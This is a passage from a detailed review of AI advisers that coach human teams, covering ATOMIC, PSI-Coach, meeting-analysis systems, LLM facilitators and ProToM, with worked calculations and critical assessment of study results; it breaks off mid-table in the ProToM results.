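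ATOMIC gets its information from seven programs that six other groups wrote. One from Carnegie Mellon measures how much the team talks, how evenly the talk is spread, and how long the team has been inactive. One from Cornell counts the requests each player has made of each teammate and how many of those the teammate has met. Another, from the polling company Gallup, estimates which player the others are likely to see as their leader. Other programs supply results from tests the players took beforehand, such as one on judging emotions from photographs of eyes.

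ATOMIC applies Bayes' rule to these measures to estimate five hidden qualities of teamwork: coordination, motivation, emotional balance, systems monitoring (keeping track of resources and surroundings) and team monitoring (helping teammates with their work). For example, more talk raises its estimate of team monitoring, and long periods of inactivity lower its estimate of systems monitoring. It then chooses among seven prompts.

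| Prompt | When ATOMIC may send it | What ATOMIC assumes it improves |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | between missions, if a player was trapped for over 15 seconds | coordination |
| Cheerleading | a player has brought a victim to a treatment area | motivation, emotional balance |
| Report drop | a player has met none of a teammate's requests | team monitoring |
| Early reminder (keep exploring) | five minutes into the mission | systems monitoring |
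| Late reminder (explore less) | ten minutes into the mission | systems monitoring |
| Best practices (help this player) | a player has at least five unmet requests | coordination |
| Prompt activity | the team has been mostly idle for a while | team monitoring, coordination |

Suppose the Transporter, Green, finds two victims and marks them for the Medic, Red, who goes to neither. A "report drop" prompt would then come about as follows:

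1. Cornell's program counts each marker as a request from Green to Red, and reports that Red has met none of them. This makes the prompt available.
2. ATOMIC updates its estimate of team monitoring from the players' test results and the amount they have been talking.
3. It calculates the expected benefit of each available prompt and compares it with sending nothing.
4. If "report drop" comes out best, ATOMIC sends it to the player with the highest leadership score, or to the whole team if nobody stands out.
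5. It removes the prompt from its list until the next mission.

In simplified form, the calculation in the third step is:

benefit = Σ [P(quality improves | prompt) − P(quality improves | no message)] − *c*

The sum is over the five qualities, weighted equally, and *c* is a penalty for making people read a message. Suppose the prompt raises the chance that team monitoring improves from 10% to 60%, and *c* is 0.2. The benefit is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the prompt is worth sending. Suppose a cheerleading message is also available, and it raises the chance of improvement by 0.5 for each of its two qualities. Its benefit is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8, so ATOMIC would send the congratulations first and the prompt afterwards.

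Pynadath and colleagues acknowledge that they chose this model's links and weights by hand, with what they call "significant guesswork", and assumed that no prompt could do harm beyond the effort of reading it. The reward does not count rescues, so ATOMIC could improve its score even if the team saved nobody.

### How teams responded to it

*Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions* (Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues, 2023) reports on 13 teams that worked with ATOMIC. These teams had the worst mission scores of any group and were the worst at completing tasks they had started, but they had the best score for collective effort, better even than teams with a human adviser. ATOMIC did not necessarily cause their poor results, because they had generally scored lower on tests of gaming skill before the missions. ATOMIC also sent fewer messages than any other adviser.

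Since ATOMIC could use each prompt only once per mission, the researchers compared the team's behaviour before and after each prompt. After the "report drop" prompt, players ignored requests less often in 12 of 18 missions. After the "best practices" prompt, the number of moments when a player had five or more unmet requests fell in only 2 of 20 missions. After the cheerleading prompt, teams completed activities more often in every mission.

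These comparisons are weaker than they look. If "report drop" had no effect and each mission were equally likely to get better or worse, 12 or more of the 18 would still improve about one time in eight. The method itself may produce the cheerleading result, because ATOMIC can send that prompt only after a player has delivered a victim. If it sends the prompt at the first delivery, there is almost nothing to count beforehand. The method may be biased against "best practices", since unmet requests tend to pile up as a mission goes on. Pynadath and colleagues offer another explanation, that these pile-ups may not have mattered to the teams because they had almost no correlation with the final score.

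In *Improving Teamwork through a Decision-Theoretic Coach in a Minecraft Search-and-Rescue Game*, Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023) checked recordings of players' speech for any sign that a team had noticed a message. Players acknowledged 14 of the 38 time reminders, 8 of the 38 prompts about requests or inactivity, and none of the cheerleading. One team responded aloud to five of its eight messages, and two teams responded to none. Players could have heeded a message without saying so, or acknowledged one without following it. For example, one team paused when a late reminder arrived in the middle of a strategy discussion, then went on with a plan that contradicted it.

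The recordings also showed a mistake in the first step of the process. Cornell's program treated markers as requests, but players sometimes placed them as notes to themselves or to pass on information. In one mission, ATOMIC suggested that somebody help Red with outstanding requests, but when a teammate asked Red about them, Red didn't know of any. In another, the same prompt led Red to describe a victim and its location, and the teammate treated the victim. In a third, Red had no request but had forgotten to pick up an old marker, so the prompt cleared up a misunderstanding that ATOMIC had not detected. A vague message can therefore help even when the reason for sending it is wrong, if the team has time to discuss it.

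### PSI-Coach

Charles River Analytics, a research company, took a different approach with its adviser, PSI-Coach, which infers each player's goals from their actions. *AI Inference of Team Effectiveness for Training and Operations* (Hyland, Lu and colleagues, 2023) describes the method, called cognitive inversion. The designers wrote a model of how goals lead to sub-goals and then to behaviour, and the program works backwards from a player's behaviour to the goals that probably produced it.

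This resembles inverse planning, except that PSI-Coach doesn't assume people act sensibly. Its model includes players who get lost, who always turn left, or who drop one job halfway through and return to it later. A player who walks past a room containing a victim may have missed the victim, or may have skipped the room to help the Medic with a critical case. PSI-Coach estimates the probability of each explanation, because the player needs a reminder only if they missed the victim.

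PSI-Coach also uses its predictions to choose when to send a message. In one mission, a Medic kept entering rooms that teammates had already reported as clear. PSI-Coach waited until the Medic seemed about to do it again before sending a message. The Medic turned round and afterwards paid more attention to teammates' reports. The timing is sensible because the Medic could act on the message immediately, whereas a reminder several minutes later would only have been criticism. However, this is a single case with no comparison, and the Medic might have turned round anyway.

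Hyland and colleagues, who all work for the company, report that cognitive inversion improved the program's real-time inferences by 35% compared with rule-based systems. They also report that it increased PSI-Coach's agreement with human coaches about interventions by 42% to 68% compared with a simpler method of inference. These are relative increases, so with a 42% increase, agreement could have risen from 20% to 28%, or from 50% to 71%.

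Agreement with coaches is a reasonable early check, because it can show whether the program detects what an expert would notice. But it doesn't show that teams rescue more people, because the coaches' own advice may not work. In Study 3, the human advisers brought no significant improvement, so a program that copied them perfectly might not have helped either.

Hyland and colleagues have since written a more general version, iHap, that builds its probability model automatically from a description of goals and behaviours. As of 2023, they had tried it only on small examples, such as working out whether a searcher had missed a room or skipped it deliberately.

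### A human adviser, an AI adviser or none

Pynadath and colleagues were surprised that teams with a human adviser scored no better than teams without one. Three people who are already talking to one another may have little use for an adviser who can only send them text messages. But the groups were small, so a human adviser could have helped a fair amount without the study detecting it. Comparing 14 teams with 15 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is slightly larger than one standard deviation, which is a very large effect.

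Players did trust the human advisers much more. They distrusted all the AI advisers, although they distrusted ATOMIC the least.

Jalal-Kamali, Gurney and colleagues (2026), in *TRIBE*, analysed the transcripts of 111 of these teams to see whether advice had changed how they talked. They sorted the 222 missions into eight groups by the topics the teams discussed, then ranked the groups by average score, from 635 to 421. They divided each transcript into tenths and checked which group each tenth most resembled. They counted a shift in a team's talk towards a higher-ranked group after a message as a positive change.

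| Adviser | Missions in the top three groups | Positive minus negative changes, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 of 28 | |
| Human | 9 of 26 | +5.5 |
| USC (ATOMIC) | 9 of 28 | +12.5 |
| Charles River Analytics | 15 of 28 | −0.4 |
| University of Arizona | 11 of 28 | −1.4 |
| MIT (DOLL) | 12 of 28 | −1.7 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 13 of 28 | −1.8 |
| Smart Information Flow Technologies (SIFT) | 12 of 28 | −1.9 |

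All six AI advisers changed how conversations developed, compared with unadvised teams, while the human adviser made no detectable difference (p = 0.31). For five of the six AI advisers, the good and bad changes roughly cancelled out.

ATOMIC looks like the exception, but its figure comes from 80 messages, of which 26 preceded a positive change and 16 a negative one. If positive and negative changes were equally likely, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in six. ATOMIC's teams also started with weaker skills, so they had more room to improve. The measure is how closely a team's conversation resembles that of a high-scoring team, which can increase without the team rescuing anyone else. Two of the four people who did this analysis, Gurney and Pynadath, had also helped build ATOMIC.

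Unadvised teams did best by this measure, with 57% of their missions in the top three groups, compared with 43% for teams with AI advisers. Jalal-Kamali and colleagues conclude that stronger teams happened to have no adviser, and that the advice was not to blame. Their evidence is the teams' talk, but most of it took place while the advisers were sending messages, so it can't cleanly separate a team's ability from the effect of advice. The skill tests that players took before the missions would be better evidence, and they do suggest that ATOMIC's teams were weaker.

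The most favourable result comes from Bendell and colleagues, who used such tests to classify teams by their potential for the task and for teamwork. They report that AI advisers had a strong positive effect on teams with low potential. This is plausible because a team that already shares information well has less to gain from a reminder. But the analysis pools six very different advisers, and dividing the comparison groups of 14 and 15 teams by potential makes them even smaller. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork*, a later paper from the same university, cites this study as evidence that an adviser without enough social intelligence can hinder a team.

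### Which messages went with better scores

Because the six advisers differed so much, researchers at the University of Central Florida classified their messages by content instead of by sender. Purely motivational messages made up 30% of the total (Williams, Bendell and colleagues, 2023, *The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions*). In one mission, an adviser sent "Keep going! Do your best teamwork" 38 times in 15 minutes (Williams, Bendell and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial Social Intelligence in Action*).

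The table combines results from both papers. Each correlation is between a message type's share of all messages in a team's second mission and the score for that mission.

| Type of message | Share of all messages | Correlation with score |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information, such as how many victims are ready to move | 3% | 0.32 |
| Mission status, such as the time remaining | 7% | 0.25 |
| Motivation | 30% | −0.24 |
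| Stating what a player seems to think or need | 14% | −0.08 |

These correlations are modest, and even the largest accounts for only about 10% of the variation in scores. For the last type, using the number of messages instead of their share gives a more negative correlation of −0.29. Williams and colleagues suggest that telling players they seem to need assistance may not help when they already know it. This is awkward for a programme that set out to build AI that understands people's minds, but an adviser can use its estimate of what somebody believes without telling them.

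None of this shows that the messages caused the scores. Advisers respond to what teams do, so a team may receive more of certain messages because it is struggling. Comparing shares of messages can also mislead, because ATOMIC can send each of its two time reminders only once. The reminders make up a large share of its messages when few other prompts apply, which is likely when the team is doing well.

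Bendell, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments*, looked at each adviser separately and found several stronger correlations. SIFT's teams scored higher when more of the messages they received were about using their roles well (0.68), and Charles River's teams scored higher when more of the messages they received shared information (0.54). ATOMIC's teams placed fewer markers when a larger share of the messages they received concerned markers (−0.60). Those messages may have discouraged teams from placing markers, or they may have gone mainly to teams that already weren't using them. Each correlation is based on only about 14 teams, and the researchers warn that they made many comparisons with a lenient threshold, so some of the findings are probably false positives.

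### The bomb-disposal study

The programme's last experiment, Study 4, was much larger. According to *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025), 276 people completed 1,095 missions in which teams of three disposed of bombs. A bomb might need a red tool, then a green one, then a blue one, all within 15 seconds of the first step. No player could carry more than two colours, so some bombs required a partner with the right tools. Teams could stop the clock and return to a shop, where they had unlimited time to plan.

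Two advisers took part: RITA, from MIT and the company Dynamic Object Language Labs, and ATLAS, from Carnegie Mellon. They were designed to give advice about teamwork, not to tell players where to go or what to do. Each message appeared in a pop-up box with a few ready-made replies, because the researchers didn't trust the language software of the time to understand free responses.

Teams with an adviser did not clearly do better than would be expected without one. The paper concentrates on how players saw their teams and advisers, and the study was not primarily a test of performance. Players on high-scoring teams thought better of their team but no better of their adviser, perhaps because they didn't think the adviser had contributed. Suggestions about distributing the work seemed to help strong teams most, whereas in Study 3 the benefit had appeared among weak teams. The advisers also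 kept no information from one mission to the next, so a player who had completed 131 missions could get the same advice as a beginner.

### Advice about teamwork and advice about the task

ATOMIC prompted players to answer their teammates, help the person who was waiting, and talk if they were stuck, which is advice that would suit almost any team. Other ASIST messages concerned a particular step, such as one telling Blue that a nearby victim was ready to be moved. An adviser needs very different knowledge to give each kind of advice.

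Suppose Red is waiting beside a critical victim and needs a second player. An adviser that suggests somebody help Red needs only to recognise requests reliably and count the unmet ones. The same method could work for a bomb-disposal team, whose members also ask one another for help. An adviser that tells Blue to go to Red now must know where both players are, which routes are blocked, and whether Blue is doing something more urgent. It also needs a way to compare the value of the two jobs, which somebody has to supply for each new task. TIC makes this comparison with a shared reward and a learned team model, and TARS makes it with a written plan.

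General advice relies on the players to share the details and decide what to do. When the prompt about Red's requests worked, it worked because Red could say what sort of victim it was and where, and the teammate could decide to go. The police officer and the firefighter in the flood can't talk to each other on the road, so telling them to share what they know would achieve nothing. Their adviser has to name a bridge or report where the other vehicle is.

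Mistakes also have different consequences. An unnecessary suggestion to help Red wastes a few seconds of conversation, although a team that gets many of them may stop reading them. An incorrect instruction to Blue can take that player away from a victim who needs help.

The limited evidence slightly favours concrete messages. Players responded most often to reminders about time, which an adviser can send with little more than a clock and the knowledge that victims found late may not reach an evacuation point. Messages that shared information or gave the mission's status were associated with higher scores, and encouragement with lower ones. But Study 3's advisers differed in what they noticed and how often they sent messages, as well as in how specific their messages were. A better test would have the same adviser look for the same problems in every team and randomly send either a general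 or a specific message when it found one.

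## Advisers that work from a team's conversation

A team that is planning a rescue or choosing a new colleague mostly talks, so an adviser has few physical actions to learn from. In the ASIST experiments, ATOMIC measured how much players talked and how evenly they shared the talking. But an adviser has to use the content of the conversation to work out what a team has decided, or what one member knows and another doesn't.

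### Recovering a plan from a meeting

People rarely state a whole plan. *Inferring Robot Task Plans from Human Team Meetings* (Been Kim, Chacha and Shah, 2013) describes an experiment in which teams planned the response to a radiation leak in a building. They had two robots, two medical crews and a mechanic, and a robot had to inspect each room before anyone entered it. One planner gave the red robot's route as rooms B, C, D, A, then corrected it to B, D, C, A. Another said "and then" the robot should inspect D, relying on the others to remember what came before.

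There were more than 10¹² possible plans, and the program had to find the one that the team had settled on. It scored each candidate like this:

P(plan | remarks) ∝ P(plan) × P(remark 1 | plan) × P(remark 2 | plan) × …

P(plan) is higher for plans that obey rules such as sending a robot in first, but it isn't zero for the others, because teams sometimes agree on a plan that won't work. Each remark counts in favour of plans that contain the actions it mentions in the same order, though the model allows for some remarks being wrong. The program can't score every plan, so it repeatedly makes small random changes to one and tends to keep the changes that raise the score.

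On average, the system correctly recovered 83% of the final plan. The researchers had made the task easier by first converting each remark into a list of actions. The system also ignored the order of the remarks, so it gave "Oops, I meant B, D, C, A" no more weight than the mistake it corrected. It would favor the correction only if other remarks or the rules of the task counted against the mistake.

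### Detecting that people left with different plans

In *Automatic Prediction of Consistency among Team Members' Understanding of Group Decisions* (2014), Joseph Kim and Shah tried to detect when a team had not agreed on something, rather than assuming agreement as Kim and colleagues did. They used recordings of four-person teams designing a television remote control. After each meeting, the members had separately written down what the team had decided. Their summaries conflicted on 47 of the 140 topics of discussion that the researchers compared.

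The program analyzes how people offer and accept options, not what they are discussing. It uses four features from earlier research on how pairs of people reach agreement. The examples in the table come from a discussion of how to find a lost remote.

| Feature | What the speaker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Partner decidable option | offers an option while the team is still gathering information | asks whether the remote should beep when lost |
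| Unendorsed option | mentions an option without expecting anyone to act on it | says that this would need a transmitter on the television |
| Proposal | offers an option once the team has the information it needs | asks a colleague to look into a small transmitter |
| Commit | accepts an option at that stage | "Okay. Sure." |

The program tells the two stages apart by treating everything before the last informative remark as information gathering. Nobody can know which remark was last until the discussion ends, so the method suits a review at the end of a meeting better than an interruption during it.

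The program records the sequence of features, who produced each one, and head gestures such as nods. It then compares the sequence with two hidden Markov models, which represent a discussion as a series of unseen stages, each with its own typical remarks. Kim and Shah trained one model on discussions that ended in agreement and the other on discussions that ended in a misunderstanding. The program picks whichever model makes the new sequence more probable.

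Kim and Shah's program was right 64.2% of the time. A program that always predicted agreement would have scored 66.4% but been useless as an adviser. Kim and Shah's program caught about 26 of the 47 misunderstandings and raised about 29 false alarms. Just under half of the topics it flagged were real misunderstandings, compared with a third of all topics, so a team would do somewhat better reviewing those than picking topics at random. *Joint Modeling of Content and Discourse Relations in Dialogues* (2017) later improved on this with features that describe how remarks relate to one another, such as an elaboration followed by several positive responses.

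Such weak predictions still seem to have helped. In *Improving Team's Consistency of Understanding in Meetings* (Kim and Shah, 2016), 30 people planned the response to a hypothetical emergency with a system that suggested topics for them to review. Their understanding, measured objectively, was 17.5% better than with a baseline interactive system. According to Kim's 2018 summary, *Intelligent Decision Support in Human Team Planning*, the teams met by text chat and received the suggestions at the end. Nods had raised the share of misunderstandings caught from 45% to 55% in the earlier tests, but text chat doesn't include them.

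Thirty people make at most 15 teams, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. But the result is plausible, because a false alarm at the end of a meeting only makes people repeat a decision they already agree on.

### One agent for each person

Kim and Shah's program can flag a topic, but it can't tell who has misunderstood it or what that person needs to hear. Westby and Riedl (2023), in *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams*, designed agents that could choose a message for a particular person. They used chat records from 29 teams of five that had tried to solve an art theft, a hidden profile task in which members must pool the different information they hold to find the right answer. To identify the culprit among five suspects, each member received one clue that everyone shared and one private clue. Teams had five minutes to chat, and most people could write to only some of their teammates.

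Westby and Riedl later assigned a simulated agent to each person. Each agent had access only to its person's clues and the messages that person sent and received. It kept one model of that person's beliefs and a separate model for each teammate in contact with them. Each model gave a probability for every suspect.

The agents couldn't read. The researchers coded each message by hand as a strong no, maybe no, maybe yes or strong yes about a suspect. They gave each type a weight *L*, above 1 for evidence in favour and below 1 for evidence against. A message about suspect *s* then changes the model of its sender:

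new P(*s*) ∝ old P(*s*) × *L* ^ (−ln old P(*s*))

Suppose a teammate writes "it might be number 4". With no earlier messages, the model of that teammate gives each suspect 20%. The message counts as a "maybe yes", which has a weight of 1.95 in the best-performing version and raises suspect 4 to 42%. If the teammate repeats the message, the estimate rises only to 57%, because the exponent shrinks as the belief grows.

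The exponent also makes the models' estimates hard to change. If a model gives suspect 4 a probability of 90% and the person it represents then writes a strong no (weight 0.35), the estimate falls only to 89%. Bayes' rule without the exponent would lower it to 76%. The smaller drop may fairly describe somebody who has made up their mind, but it would make an adviser slow to detect when that person changes their mind.

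An agent reaches its own answer by multiplying the probabilities from all its models. A parameter, α, sets how much the teammates count, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as the agent's own person). The agents did best with α at 0.95.

An agent chooses what to send by looking for differences between its models. For each teammate, it takes the messages it has already seen and calculates how each would change that teammate's beliefs. It picks the one that would bring them closest to its own person's beliefs, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

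D(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(*s*) ln [Q(*s*) / P(*s*)]

Here Q is what the person the agent assists believes, and P is what the teammate would believe after the message. D is 0 when the two agree. If no message would reduce D, the agent sends nothing. For example, if the person the agent assists has learned that suspect 2 has an alibi and a teammate still seems to suspect them, passing on the alibi removes most of the difference. But the rule brings teammates into agreement with one person, so if that person is wrong, the agent will spread the mistake.

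Westby and Riedl replayed the recorded chats and let each agent send at most one extra message to each neighbouring agent, so no person received any of these messages.

| Who answered | Extra messages | Correct culprit |
|---|---|---|
| The 145 people | none | 66.2% |
| The agents | none | 77.2% |
| The agents | chosen at random | 79.0% |
| The agents | chosen by the rule | 82.1% |

Carefully chosen messages did about three percentage points better than random ones. The gap between people and agents was larger, but it comes from the agents working out the answer themselves, which an adviser isn't supposed to do. The simulation also assumes that whoever receives a message will use it as well as an agent does. But in Westby and Riedl's data, people gave too little weight to vague messages and did worse when they had more teammates to listen to, so an extra message might help a person less than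 it helped an agent, or add to the overload.

The findings about people have stronger evidence behind them. The content of a team's messages predicted how well it did, while the number of messages did not. Better teams shared surprising information early and spent the end confirming their conclusion. Westby and Riedl scored each message by how much it should surprise its recipient, given what the sender could know about the recipient. Scores from the first quarter of the chat explained about 8% of the variation in final results. The usual measure, the photographs-of-eyes test that ASIST players took, explains at most 3%. An adviser could use such scores early in a task to identify teams that need help, although they leave most of the difference between teams unexplained.

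### Language models as facilitators

Language models can read a chat directly, so no one has to code it by hand. Two large experiments have tested them as facilitators, which manage a discussion without taking a side. Both experiments used hidden profile tasks and text chat, and the model was not given the right answer in either.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025), groups of five chose a city to host a sporting event. The full set of facts favoured one city, but each member's own facts favoured another. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), groups of three chose among candidates for a professorship.

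| | Alsobay and colleagues | Córdova and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
| Groups | 281, of which 70 had the model | 138, of which 92 had the model |
| Comparison | no facilitator, a single written reminder to share information, or a human facilitator | no facilitator |
| When the model sent messages | every 90 seconds, and whenever somebody addressed it | when it judged that a message would help |
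| How often | about 7 messages in 10 minutes | at least 98% of participants saw a summary, and 56–76% saw a challenge to the group's favourite |
| Correct decisions with the model | 23% | 56.5% |
| Correct decisions without it | 31% with no facilitator, 21% with the reminder, 30% with a human | 32.6% |

GPT-4o got people to share more. It often addressed quiet members by name, and in 61% of its groups every member contributed at least one new fact, compared with 39% of groups without a facilitator. Its groups also mentioned about three more of the 30 available facts. But their decisions were no better, and the differences in decision quality between the four conditions were within the range of chance.

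Alsobay and colleagues also calculated what each group would have chosen by counting the good and bad points that its members had mentioned. The best city would have won in 63% of the groups with GPT-4o and in 60% of those with no facilitator. Most groups had therefore shared enough information to choose the best city but didn't use it well. Members gave more weight to facts about the city they had each preferred at the start, and asking for more facts does little to correct that.

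GPT-4o's messages were also long, averaging 79 words compared with nine for the human facilitators. Seven messages of that length total about 550 words, which takes at least two minutes of a ten-minute discussion to read. Some participants complained of feeling rushed.

Córdova and colleagues designed a GPT-5 facilitator to intervene only when it would help. Each time somebody posted a message, GPT-5 scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100: a summary, a nudge to a quiet member, and an argument against the candidate the group seemed to prefer. If the highest score was above 70, GPT-5 wrote that intervention in fewer than 75 words. If a participant posted a new message in the meantime, the system discarded the draft and scored the interventions again. In half of the groups with GPT-5, everyone saw the same facilitator messages, while in the other half each member had a private facilitator.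 Both versions led to 26 correct decisions in 46 groups, compared with 15 in 46 without a facilitator, but participants preferred the shared one. Some disliked not knowing what the private facilitators had told the others.

The two experiments also used different tasks, in ways that favoured GPT-5, so the difference in results may not be due only to the better timing or the newer model. Participants knew that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings, and the researchers instructed GPT-5 to list how many of these each candidate had so far. Once the ratings were in the chat, its summaries therefore gave the counts that identified the best candidate. GPT-4o also kept track of pros and cons, but its groups still had to judge how much each one mattered. The shared version of GPT-5 also had information about which member held which kind of information, though not the ratings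 themselves, so it could identify whom to ask about teaching or funding. An adviser in a real meeting would seldom have this information.

The groups also differed in their initial leanings. In the hiring task, each of the three members had information that favoured a different candidate, so one already leaned towards the right one. In the city task, all five members leaned towards the same wrong answer.

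Finally, a hiring decision counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Groups with GPT-5 were much more likely to vote unanimously for a candidate. Part of the gain may therefore come from groups that would otherwise have split two to one for the best candidate, which most committees would count as correct. Alsobay and colleagues instead counted the majority's choice.

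### What people say and what they do

Words can reveal an intent before anyone has moved. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, combined words with inverse planning. Their program watches a person and a robot in a maze and works out which of four gems they are trying to reach:

P(*g* | words, actions) ∝ P(*g*) × P(words | plan for *g*) × P(actions | plan for *g*)

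The language model GPT-3 supplies the middle term, the probability that someone following a given plan would say those words. Suppose the person says "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" and two of the four gems are behind that door. The request has a probability of 0.4 if the team wants either of those two gems and 0.05 if it wants either of the others. Each gem behind the door then goes from a 25% to a 44% chance of being the goal before anyone takes a step. If the person next makes a move that is four times as likely for one of those two gems as for any other gem, the chance for that gem rises to 76%. The move alone would have raised it to only 57%.

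The program's estimates closely matched those of 120 people who watched the same scenes (correlation 0.96). The program and the people both settled on a goal sooner when they had the instruction, and both used the team's actions to work out what the instruction left unclear. However, Ying and colleagues wrote the instructions themselves to fit what the team went on to do, and nobody in these scenes changed their mind or said the wrong thing.

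When teammates state their plans, an adviser can be slower to notice that a plan has changed. Suppose the flood rescuers have a radio and the officer says "I'm going to the north bridge". An adviser that takes such statements to be true 95% of the time starts out 95% sure that the officer is going there. The officer then hears that the road is blocked and turns south without mentioning it. If each move south is four times as likely from somebody going to the south bridge as from somebody going to the north bridge, the adviser still gives the north bridge 83% after one move and 54% after two, then 23% after the third. An adviser that ignored the radio and started from even odds would favour the south bridge after one move.

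Agreement can mislead in the same way. "Okay. Sure." counts as a commitment in Kim and Shah's scheme, but the person who says it may have a different transmitter in mind. Silence is also hard to interpret, because a member who says nothing may have nothing to add, may know a fact that would change the decision, or, like the trainee giving protamine, may not know that anything is wrong.

Actions are harder to leave out than words, since the trainee has to give the drug. But they often come too late for the adviser to help, and one action can have several explanations. A rescuer who stops at a crossroads may be lost, waiting for a partner or looking at a map. Actions also reveal little about knowledge a person hasn't yet had reason to use, and that knowledge is most of what matters in a hiring decision.

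An adviser that follows both what the team says and what it does can at least notice when the two conflict. After the officer's first move south, it could ask "Are you still going to the north bridge?" instead of waiting two more moves to find out.

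## ProToM: advice to people who pursue separate goals

The flood rescuers, surgical teams and ASIST players all shared a goal with their teammates, but people who merely share a space often have different goals. Two cooks in one kitchen may each be making their own dish, and one could save the other a long walk by passing a tomato across the counter. Bortoletto and colleagues built ProToM to find such opportunities. It observes two people, infers each person's goal, and suggests that one help the other when this would save more time than it takes.

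ProToM uses the term "prosocial behaviour" for actions that benefit others even when they don't serve one's own goals. "ToM" stands for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people want and believe.

### What changes from TIC and TARS

Bortoletto and colleagues see TIC and TARS as the closest earlier work, because both observe people and advise them. By their account, TIC tells a team which intent to follow, while TARS assumes a fixed plan and sends messages to prevent failures or break deadlocks. They write that ProToM, in contrast, supports a sequence of decisions, doesn't assume that people share a goal, and can save time as well as prevent failure.

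The point about goals is the clearest, since Seo and colleagues built TIC for a shared objective and MIT AeroAstro describes TARS as serving a common goal. The other two points fit TIC less well, because it also looks ahead to the end of the task, and in Movers it was meant to save time. They fit TARS better, because Zhang designed it to respond only to the risk of failure. If both cooks are going to finish eventually, TARS is not designed to send a message, even if they could save each other a lot of walking.

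Both of ProToM's test games began as cooperative tasks. One is Doors, Keys & Gems, the maze game in which Ying and colleagues inferred a team's goal from its words and actions. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (2024), Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues used it to test a robot assistant that helps a person reach a gem by fetching keys and unlocking doors, each of which opens with a key of the same colour. ProToM replaces the robot, which had no gem of its own to collect, with a second person who wants a different gem.

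The other game is a kitchen modelled on the video game Overcooked. *Too many cooks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used it to study agents that divide up shared cooking tasks. Bortoletto and colleagues gave each cook a separate recipe and added doors that split the kitchen into rooms, and a cook can see only the room they are in.

### From actions to a message

ProToM starts by sampling what each person might believe about the things they can't see. In the gem game everyone sees the whole grid, so one sample per person is enough. In the kitchen, ProToM keeps five guesses per cook about where that cook thinks things are, a number chosen to keep the advice fast enough for live games. The guesses affect how ProToM interprets behaviour. If Bob walks past a room with a tomato in it, this is evidence against his making the tomato dish only if he knows the tomato is there.

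Next, ProToM uses inverse planning to update the probability of each person's possible goals after every action. The gem game has four possible goals, one per gem, and the kitchen has three, since a cook may be making a tomato, lettuce or onion dish.

ProToM then lists the messages that are feasible at that moment. In the gem game, it can suggest that one person unlock a door for the other or hand over a key. In the kitchen, it can suggest passing an item across a counter or picking up a particular item. Suggestions to pick up a particular item are mainly for settling conflicts, as when both cooks are going for the same tomato and one could easily use another. Following a single message can take several actions. Someone who agrees to unlock a door may have to fetch the key first, and a cook whose hands are full has to put something down.

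For each message *f*, ProToM estimates how many steps it would save. In simplified form:

U(*f*) = Σ P(*g*) × [steps without *f* − steps with *f*]

Here *g* is a pair of goals, one for each person, and the sum covers every possible pair. "Steps" means the total number of steps that both people need to reach their goals. ProToM assumes that the recipient will follow the message.

Even the best message has to pass two thresholds before ProToM sends it. The expected saving must be greater than φ, which is 0 in the gem game and 2 in the kitchen. The message must also make a difference to what the person does, since there is no point in asking Bob to open a door that he is about to open anyway. The threshold for this check, ε, is 0.1 in the gem game and 0.3 in the kitchen. Bortoletto and colleagues chose the values by trying several on a separate set of scenarios. (The search they describe covered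 values from 0 to 1, so it is unclear where the 2 came from.)

Finally, ProToM fills in a template to explain its advice. In the kitchen, the explanation includes the dish that the other cook seems to be making and one of two reasons to help: the cook can't get the item without help, or getting it alone would take much longer. The template keeps the explanation clear, but the dish will be wrong if ProToM has inferred the wrong goal.

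### A worked case with a door and a key

Suppose Bob wants the yellow gem, which is in the open, ten steps away. Alice wants either the blue gem, which is behind a red door, or the green gem, which is in the open. The red key is near Bob and far from Alice. To keep the arithmetic short, assume ProToM is already sure of Bob's goal.

At first, Alice is equally likely to want either gem. She then takes a step towards the red door. She had an 80% chance of taking that step if she wants the blue gem and a 20% chance if she wants the green one, so the probability that she wants the blue gem rises to 80%. ProToM can now compare its options. Each sum in the table gives Alice's steps first and then Bob's.

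| Message | Total steps if Alice wants blue (80%) | Total steps if Alice wants green (20%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 + 10 = 40 | 12 + 10 = 22 | 36.4 |
| Bob, unlock the red door for Alice | 14 + 18 = 32 | 12 + 18 = 30 | 31.6 |
| Bob, hand Alice the red key | 20 + 16 = 36 | 12 + 16 = 28 | 34.4 |

Unlocking the door saves 4.8 steps on average, and handing over the key saves 2. Bob's own route doesn't pass near the key, so he would be unlikely to unlock the door without a message. ProToM therefore asks him to unlock it.

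Before Alice moved, the odds were even. With the same step counts, unlocking the door then would have been as likely to waste eight steps as to save eight, so the expected saving would have been 0. Because 0 doesn't exceed φ, ProToM would have waited.

If Bob agrees, he gains nothing and reaches his gem after 18 steps instead of 10. If Alice wanted the green gem all along, his detour doesn't help her either.

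### Results with simulated players

Bortoletto and colleagues first tested ProToM on simulated players. They divided the scenarios into three kinds: those where both players do well alone, those where help is useful because it saves time, and those where help is necessary because one player can't finish without it. They compared ProToM with no adviser, an adviser that picked messages at random, seven language and reasoning models, and an "oracle" version of ProToM that knew the players' true goals.

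Speed-up is the average length of a game without advice, divided by its length with advice, minus 1. A speed-up of 0 means advice made no difference, and 1 means it halved the game's length.

| | Doors, Keys & Gems | Overcooked |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios (help not needed / useful / necessary) | 6 / 8 / 6 | 7 / 7 / 7 |
| Both players finished, with ProToM | 100% | 100% |
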